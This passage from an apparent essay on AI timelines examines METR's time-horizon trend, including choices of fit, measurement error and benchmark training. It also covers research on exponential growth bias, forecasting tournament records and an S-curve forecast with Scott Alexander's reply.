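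Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) gives the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and does not take the specific number literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of 16 hours or more and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that completes nearly every task could be slightly or far too good for the test, and METR had too few hard tasks left to tell which.

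METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Faisal adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

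Both reports, written less than two years after the original chart, also say that it showed a doubling every four months. In March 2025, METR gave seven months as its main figure and mentioned four only as a possibility.

The seven-month line forecast much too little growth. On that line, a 50-minute horizon would double three times by November 2026, to just under seven hours. If the best models can now manage a 40-hour working week, their horizon is about six times as long. The change of tasks makes the comparison less reliable, but the gap was visible before November. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval was about twice the line's value for February 2026. A forecast that growth would flatten out would have been even less accurate.

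Going from a working week to a working month requires only two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent pace and 14 months at the old one. METR's range of late 2028 to early 2031 therefore now looks late at either pace.

### Which stretch of the line to trust

Before extending the chart, a forecaster has to choose which models to fit the line to. METR's figures from January 2026 show how much the forecast depends on that choice.

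| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | When the 1.1 pace reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates in the last column start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. METR kept its earlier estimates for models from before 2023. METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, though six and a half would be closer.

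All of these doubling times come from the same chart on the same day, and "trust the trendline" doesn't help forecasters choose between them. A longer record has more points and is less exposed to flukes, but a shorter one is better if the technology has changed, as it did when companies began to train reasoning models. The slogan's appeal was that forecasters didn't need a theory of what drives progress, but they need one to argue that the technology has changed.

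Results so far support neither the trend fitted to the longest period nor the one fitted to the shortest. Extending the three trends in Time Horizon 1.1 to the date of the November update gives horizons of about 19, 36 and 90 hours, with a 40-hour working week falling between the last two.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written soon after the January update, gives an example of a reasoned choice. It accepts a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and attributes it to companies quickly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. They could do that cheaply while it used a small part of their computing, but further increases would cost too much once it used a sizeable part. The post therefore predicts a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

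This is a sensible argument, but the figure of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet. A reader of the post thought the 80% horizons already showed one, because they had stagnated after GPT-4, jumped with the first reasoning models and then returned to their earlier slope. That evidence is weak, because the 80% figures are especially sensitive to how METR fits its curves. For recent models, other reasonable fitting methods can double them.

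Forecasters also have to choose what shape of curve to fit. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. But using the January 2026 data, the post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four reasonable models that fit about equally well and disagree strongly about the future. The record is therefore better evidence for another few doublings than for any particular curve several years out.

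The chart also leaves out models that companies have not released publicly, and METR skips some released models for lack of time. The omission of unreleased models matters if companies now keep their best models internal for longer than they used to. Mowshowitz grants that the public models on Anthropic's capability index, taken alone, could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

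### Few long tasks, and uncertain lengths

The top end of the chart is based on little data. In a list of the chart's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors admits having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined the sources of error in its time-horizon estimates, using Opus 4.6 as the main example. The model's published time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone. This is mainly because Opus 4.6 did so well on four public machine-learning research tasks, one of which Opus 4.5 had never solved. METR suspects the gap arises because a handful of tasks can decide the result.

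Failing a few easy tasks can also lengthen a strong model's measured horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so these failures make the best fit shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record.

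METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest. It thinks 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The most extreme values in noisy data are likely to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30 percent, although METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

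These errors greatly affect comparisons between two models, but they have much less effect on when the line reaches a given level. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 sets the line back by three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the recent pace. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November that carries the uncertainty about human times through to the final trend. It includes the uncertainty from failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no person finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as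 the usual spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is still only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. The METR author attributes this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most long tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent mistake in estimating them could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

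Suppose, for illustration, METR's five-hour tasks really take two and a half hours, while its estimates for tasks of an hour or less are right. The record from GPT-2's second or two to Opus 4.5's five hours covers more than 13 doublings, so losing one would barely change the long-run pace. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, horizons grew from 60 to 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months. With one fewer doubling, the doubling time would rise from under four months to more than six, and most of the acceleration of 2025 would disappear.

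Later results make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Models went from five hours to 40, another three doublings, in about a year. For the true pace to have returned to a doubling every seven months, METR's overestimates would have to have kept growing. That is possible, since Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

There could also be an error in the other direction. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. Stronger people would finish faster, making long tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional. Progress would then have been faster than the chart shows.

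### Training for the same kind of task

Others share Becker's suspicion that companies train their models on similar work. In December 2025 a critic counted only 14 one-to-four-hour tasks in METR's original set, the range the leading models were passing through that year. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A company could buy or generate similar practice problems, and if its model then solved one or two more of the 14, the model's horizon would visibly lengthen. The critic didn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and companies have commercial reasons to want models that are good at cybersecurity and machine learning.

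Little evidence supports the cruder suspicion that companies train on the test itself. About 85 percent of METR's tasks are private. When METR leaves out the public ones, most models' 50% horizons stay within 5 to 10 percent of the overall figure. METR asked Anthropic about the exception, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The complaint about similar tasks is much stronger, and METR's list of limits largely concedes it. Any task that a program can mark can also be used for training. To build a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to make more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard.

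METR's best reply is that it finds similar trends elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. They also scored their own longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, including self-driving and computer use. The data were noisy, but taken together they pointed to a similar trend.

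Time horizons differed between fields far more than their growth rates did. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If AGI requires AI to be good at everything, its arrival depends on the field that is furthest behind. At seven months per doubling, a field with horizons 100 times shorter would take almost four years to reach the level software had already reached.

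A critic answering in Transformer argued that the other benchmarks are not independent support. The critic said that many of them also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long those tasks take humans, and that the leading companies train hard for all of them. This is a good objection, because tests with the same flaw can agree with one another and still be wrong. It is less convincing for self-driving, which the makers of language models have little reason to train for. Nobody has yet shown that the trend is much slower on messy work, although Kwa and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out a much slower trend across the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

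### The choice of vertical axis

METR's time horizons form a straight line only on a log scale, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks roughly straight on a linear scale for many of the same models over the same years. Ability has no natural unit, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the unit chosen.

METR measures horizons in hours of human work because people can picture them, but doubling the hours doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises almost as METR assumes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore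 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may therefore come from the scale. The scale doesn't explain the later rise from one hour to a working week, unless the long tasks that METR has only begun to use include another easy stretch.

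The critic who counted the 14 tasks also suspected that assuming a logistic curve gives METR its straight line almost automatically. A METR researcher replied that curves of other shapes produce the same trend. The researcher thinks the line is straight because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the log scale and models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. So the logistic curve isn't the cause of the straight line, but the doubling time partly depends on which tasks METR happened to collect.

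A different definition of success changes the pace much more. People fail at long tasks too. In the original study, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the main group of tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. They would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. Both measures use METR's data, but this one compares models directly with people, which is closer to what most definitions of AGI require. However, it depends heavily on how hard METR's testers tried and when they gave up.

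It is also unclear where AGI belongs on METR's axis. A system that can do everything a skilled person can would presumably manage projects of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a straight line on a log scale never reaches infinity. The METR author thinks this is a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, but warns that there is little data on how quickly. In a timelines model from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, changing a single parameter for this effect can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over several exchanges, so it couldn't say what a three-year horizon would mean for office work.

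A sudden change in a trend's slope survives most changes of scale. Stretching an axis smoothly can turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it can't create a sudden change of slope. If a score starts to rise twice as fast one spring, every smoothly related score also starts to rise twice as fast then. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is not quite smooth in this sense, which is a reason to check METR's acceleration against a measure built in another way.

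One such check is Epoch AI's test for acceleration, which found a faster pace on three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's chart with ECI and finds that progress on both became about twice as fast in 2024. METR's choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the speedup.

Epoch AI is cautious about generalizing this result, because few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to reveal a change of pace. It would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

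## The claim that doubters fail to grasp exponential growth

Supporters of short timelines also use METR's chart to explain why other people doubt them. In a September 2025 blog post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, said that commentators who spoke of an AI bubble or a plateau were repeating a mistake from early 2020, when Covid-19 cases were still few but multiplying quickly. On this account, people doubt short timelines because they are bad at imagining exponential growth, not because they have a better theory of where AI is heading.

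### Schrittwieser's forecasts

Schrittwieser argued that anyone who extrapolated the early case numbers could have predicted the pandemic's timing and scale, yet politicians and journalists kept treating it as a remote possibility. He saw two similar errors about AI. Some people noticed that models made mistakes when programming and concluded that they would never program as well as people, although a few years earlier AI writing programs at all had been science fiction. Others talked to two successive models, noticed little difference and decided that progress had stopped.

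The second habit really is a poor way to judge a trend. If time horizons double every seven months, a model released three months after another has a horizon only about 35 percent longer, and few conversations include a task long enough to show the difference.

He extrapolated from two sets of data. The first was METR's chart, on which GPT-5 had recently reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Because that chart covers mainly software, he added GDPval, a test OpenAI had published a few days earlier. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in nearly half the comparisons. GDPval is much weaker support for a trendline than METR's chart, because the models tested on it came out over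 little more than a year.

He drew three predictions from these and considered them relatively conservative. Models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. At least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first prediction came true if a 50 percent success rate is good enough. Reaching eight hours by the end of June 2026 required the horizon to double about every six months from GPT-5's level, slightly faster than METR's long-run pace. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, and by May even the low end of METR's estimate for the best model was above eight. But an employer would hardly say that someone who fails half the time can work alone for a day. Todd notes that the horizon for 80 percent reliability reached three hours only in April,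 so by that stricter standard the prediction probably didn't come true on time.

The second prediction came true early on the test he used. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. However, GDPval tasks come with full instructions and require one finished product, while much expert work consists of deciding what to do. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models may have matched experts at many well-specified tasks without matching them at their jobs.

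### The experiments on exponential growth bias

Schrittwieser's forecasts could be good even if he is wrong about why others disagreed. His psychological premise, that people misjudge exponential growth, has decades of research behind it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of that research, defines the bias, following the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, as the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

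In classic experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five consecutive years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the series gives about 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last increase of 93 gets 613. It was common for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their estimates, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

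Psychologists returned to the subject during the pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people perceived the spread of the virus as linear and so underestimated it. Correcting the error significantly increased their support for social distancing. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated a March 2020 American online experiment with German students that November. The researchers chose students because they expected this group to be among the least likely to make the mistake. The students had also lived through months of news about exponential spread, but their bias was about as strong as the Americans'. One simple educational intervention reduced it.

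*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* tested whether wording affects people's estimates of exponential growth. Participants received either a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time, and had to estimate either numbers of cases or a span of time. Doubling times produced less bias than growth rates. When asked about other people's answers, 83 percent of participants given a growth rate and 91 percent of those given a doubling time thought that others would underestimate the number of cases. Participants who had to estimate case numbers still underestimated them.

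That last result should worry people on both sides of the AI debate, because knowing about the bias and expecting it in others offers little protection against it. Someone who tells doubters that they don't understand exponentials may well be underestimating the same curve.

The finding about wording weakens the claim when it is made against doubters who have studied the evidence. METR reports its trend as a doubling time and draws it on a log scale, so readers don't have to do the compounding that participants got wrong. The bias is therefore a more plausible explanation of casual public opinion than of a researcher's objections to METR's chart.

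### From a common bias to a particular doubter

In the laboratory, the experimenter decides that the growth will continue, so the question has a correct answer of about 22,000, and a participant who answers 613 is wrong. If the experimenter had added that the factories causing the pollution might close after two years, a much lower answer could have been reasonable. Doubters about AGI mostly dispute whether the growth will continue and whether the growing quantity amounts to AGI, both of which the experimenters hold fixed. Naam's objection about real work, for example, does not involve misjudging growth.

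One could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking doubters how long the best model's time horizon will be in two years if it keeps doubling every seven months. Someone with the bias might say three or four times as long as today's, while someone who answers "about eleven times" has understood the exponential and disagrees about something else. Schrittwieser reports no such test and infers the bias mainly from the doubt itself.

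The bias still gives us a reason to distrust a vague feeling that some level of ability must be decades away, especially when the person has never worked out the dates. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. But the bias does not weaken an argument that training data will run out, because that argument doesn't depend on intuitive extrapolation.

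The comparison with Covid-19 is also weak because the epidemic's growth was better understood. In February 2020 epidemiologists knew that each infected person passed the virus to more than one other and that almost nobody was immune, and they could estimate how long each round of infection took. They had also seen exponential growth in the early stages of earlier epidemics. They could therefore give reasons for expecting the next few doublings, and they knew that immunity or a change in how people behaved would end the growth. Nobody has derived METR's doubling time from equally secure facts about chips, data and researchers. The early part of a curve doesn't show where growth will level off, and there is no accepted theory that predicts this for AI.

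Epidemics also supply counterexamples, although in the one Schrittwieser chose, the people who trusted the trendline were right. Ebola grew almost exponentially in parts of Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. That September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that the two countries could have as many as 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. Conditions did change, and the whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The calculation was useful as a warning but would have been badly wrong as a forecast.

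### Did forecasters expect too little?

Forecasting contests give better evidence than an analogy because the participants wrote down numbers in advance. Those numbers can show whether people expected too little progress and whether a simple extrapolation would have done better. Schrittwieser's claim holds only if both are true.

The best-known forecasting miss concerns MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created the benchmark, opened a contest for professional forecasters with $5,000 in prizes per question. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 percent. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3. They also expected 57.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the result was 68. Both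 results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so low effort or a clumsy website doesn't explain the miss in the contest. Of the contest's other two benchmarks, video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the model improved somewhat more slowly.

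Exponential growth bias is a poor explanation of the forecasters' miss on MATH. They had in effect projected exponential growth, expecting the score to nearly double in the first year and to pass 50 percent by 2025, a sevenfold rise in four years. Steinhardt had thought this too aggressive. Then a single new model from Google passed 50 percent in the first year. Google released the result on the day of the first-year deadline, so the forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

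A larger tournament in 2022 showed the same pattern. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. The institute checked how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved.

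| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who usually start from how often similar events happen, did worse on AI than the specialists, though the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general inability to imagine growth would not lead forecasters to underestimate some technologies and overestimate others.

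AI experts have sometimes overestimated progress. In 2016, researchers asked 352 of them when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that the experts had predicted too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90 percent confidence intervals. The experts had been confident that AI would by then beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

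People who expected rapid progress also forecast 2025 benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were also nearly exact for a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, but 20 points too low for cybersecurity contests and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified.

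Their worst error was expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

In his review of the 18 months to October 2026, Todd finds that most forecasts were too low. His own were higher than most people's but still too low. He expected models to score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53 percent a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most people expected time horizons at 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end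 of 2026, while Todd expected six, which looks about right.

One of the two reasons he gives for his errors is close to Schrittwieser's diagnosis. He had not fully appreciated that if progress is steady on a log scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20, rather than one from 10 to 12. Although he was an unusually bullish forecaster writing about AI timelines, he had been thinking linearly. His rule works only for low scores, because a score above 50 percent cannot double. Doubling the odds of a right answer avoids this problem, and takes a score from 2 percent to about 4, from 10 to about 18, and from 50 to about 67.

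The other reason is that in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or give way to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. These forecasts turned out too low because the faster trend continued, but they were a reasonable response to the evidence he had and did not come from misperceiving growth.

Other forecasters have since changed their minds. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

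### Would extending the line have done better?

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants against two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

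This supports the advice to trust trendlines, but less than it seems to, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute explains that the algorithms scored well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicts no change would have done terribly on AI benchmarks. Its success on the full set shows that forecasters generally expect too many dramatic events, which is closer to what sceptics say about AGI.

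For AI alone, a few forecasts can be set beside what the existing trend implied at the time.

| Quantity | Forecast | Existing trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | too few earlier results to fit one | 50.3% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $13–19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| METR's 50% time horizon, mid-2026 | 8 hours (Schrittwieser) | about 6.5 hours | 16 hours or more |
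| METR's 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra) | just under 20 hours | about 40 hours by November |

Wherever a trend existed, extending it also gave too low a figure. The range for revenue takes the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and applies the growth that many respondents assumed, two to three times a year. The respondents had extrapolated, but growth sped up, and revenue grew 4.8 times. Extending the trend was no less accurate than the median forecast here, but it did not correct the error. Cybersecurity contests support Schrittwieser's claim better, because Epoch AI suggests that some people forecast too low by ignoring the existing trend and reasoning that the test was hard.

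A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested forecasting progress on MATH from how fast scores rose on other benchmarks in the year after their release, as a better outside view than extending a line. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have thought a sudden jump on MATH much more likely.

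Cotra's forecast shows most clearly that the choice of trendline matters. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. Both figures were too low, though hers was closer.

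Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the forecast. Opus 4.6 had just reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months at that pace. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

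Cotra's March figure may prove too high. At METR's latest pace, the best models' time horizon would grow from about 40 hours in November to a little over 50 by the end of December. Her January figure would then be too low by a factor of about two, and her March figure too high by about the same factor. METR changed its tasks in between, so the second comparison is only rough.

In March she also gave a reason why the line might bend upwards. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide among several people, since each decision depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and many such projects may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly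 might itself take two months. Her argument depends on how the work can be divided, which a forecast based only on extending the line would not consider.

Her other forecasts were less tied to a single graph. In January she had listed ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five about an 80 percent chance and five about a 20 percent chance. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Models had finished Pokémon games and earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. They had also proved enough new theorems that she considered her hardest mathematical milestone beaten "in spirit". She could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was still far off. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster overall than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics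 roughly on schedule. She cautioned that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

Skill at forecasting next year's scores is weak evidence of being right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not correlated with views on long-term risk. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

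### The forecasts that were too high

Company leaders have often predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. In three of the four misses, Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. In the fourth, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. The only correct prediction was of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

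Todd is kinder to the company leaders, whom he finds only a little too optimistic. He says that anyone who had assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. An error of a year or less can still be large as a proportion of the forecast, since 18 months is three times as long as six. If the same factor applied to a prediction of AGI in three years, AGI would take nine. It makes a great difference for AGI whether such errors stay at about a year or grow with the length of the forecast, and we can't tell from the record which they do.

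*AI 2027*, the scenario led by Kokotajlo, can be scored in more detail because it contains many dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

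Some people forecast too much progress because they reasoned from the shape of a curve. In the 2025 survey, several respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified had entered the steep part of an S-curve, where benchmark scores usually rise quickly toward the maximum. They forecast close to 90 percent, but the best score was 80.9 percent.

How the record of past predictions looks depends heavily on who collects it. AI Forecast Ledger selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only failed and still-open predictions, so no forecast can enter it as a success. Aschenbrenner's footnote has the opposite slant because it lists doubters whose predictions failed. The surveys and tournaments are more trustworthy because someone set the questions beforehand and then scored every answer. Kucharski, in *Exponentially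 counterintuitive*, recommends that people write their predictions down because those who fail to imagine exponential growth are also reluctant to remember that they failed. Enthusiasts whose predicted dates have passed have the same incentive to forget.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the trendline argument. He was confident that exponential growth in computing would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power did keep growing exponentially, but no computer of 2010 had such abilities. Moravec understood exponential growth but overestimated what computing power alone would achieve.

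## An S-curve forecast and Scott Alexander's reply, 2026

Most people who expect AI progress to level off don't say when, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani gave a date in February 2026. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point, where growth stops steepening, had fallen on 6 June 2025. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later published a version of their paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). By then Scott Alexander had made the forecast his chief example in "The Sigmoids Won't Save You", his May essay against doubters who rely on S-curves.

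### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani compared how closely the curves fit the horizons of 15 leading models, using mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the measurements. The error was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Since the horizons are in minutes, the square roots of those figures give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

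The sigmoid also implies a low ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original estimates as 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The inflection point was therefore at about 100 minutes. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the ceiling was about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. If the curve was right, AI would never reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person half a working day.

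The paper also offers a more elaborate model, which splits ability into base ability and reasoning ability. Each improves along its own S-curve, and total ability is their product. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the proportional growth rates of its factors, so total ability could speed up when reasoning models arrived, even though base ability was already slowing. Growth stalls once both parts near their ceilings.

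An appendix covers the general case, in which any number of S-curves multiply and their midpoints are evenly spaced. If the spacing is wide enough, the total is at least a quarter of its ceiling once the last midpoint has passed, so at most two doublings remain. The result is sound, but the forecast depends on no further S-curve appearing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani name other sources of progress they left out, including data engineering and network architecture, and say their assumption that abilities multiply still needs substantial testing.

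They acknowledge that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. They also accept that forecasts of this kind can't generally be checked in advance, and that choosing between curves takes knowledge of the field as well as data. They call their model a compelling alternative to exponential growth, not a definitive rebuttal. The conference version has a firmer title than those caveats support, though in its abstract they still say their goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast.

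### Misses in minutes and misses in ratios

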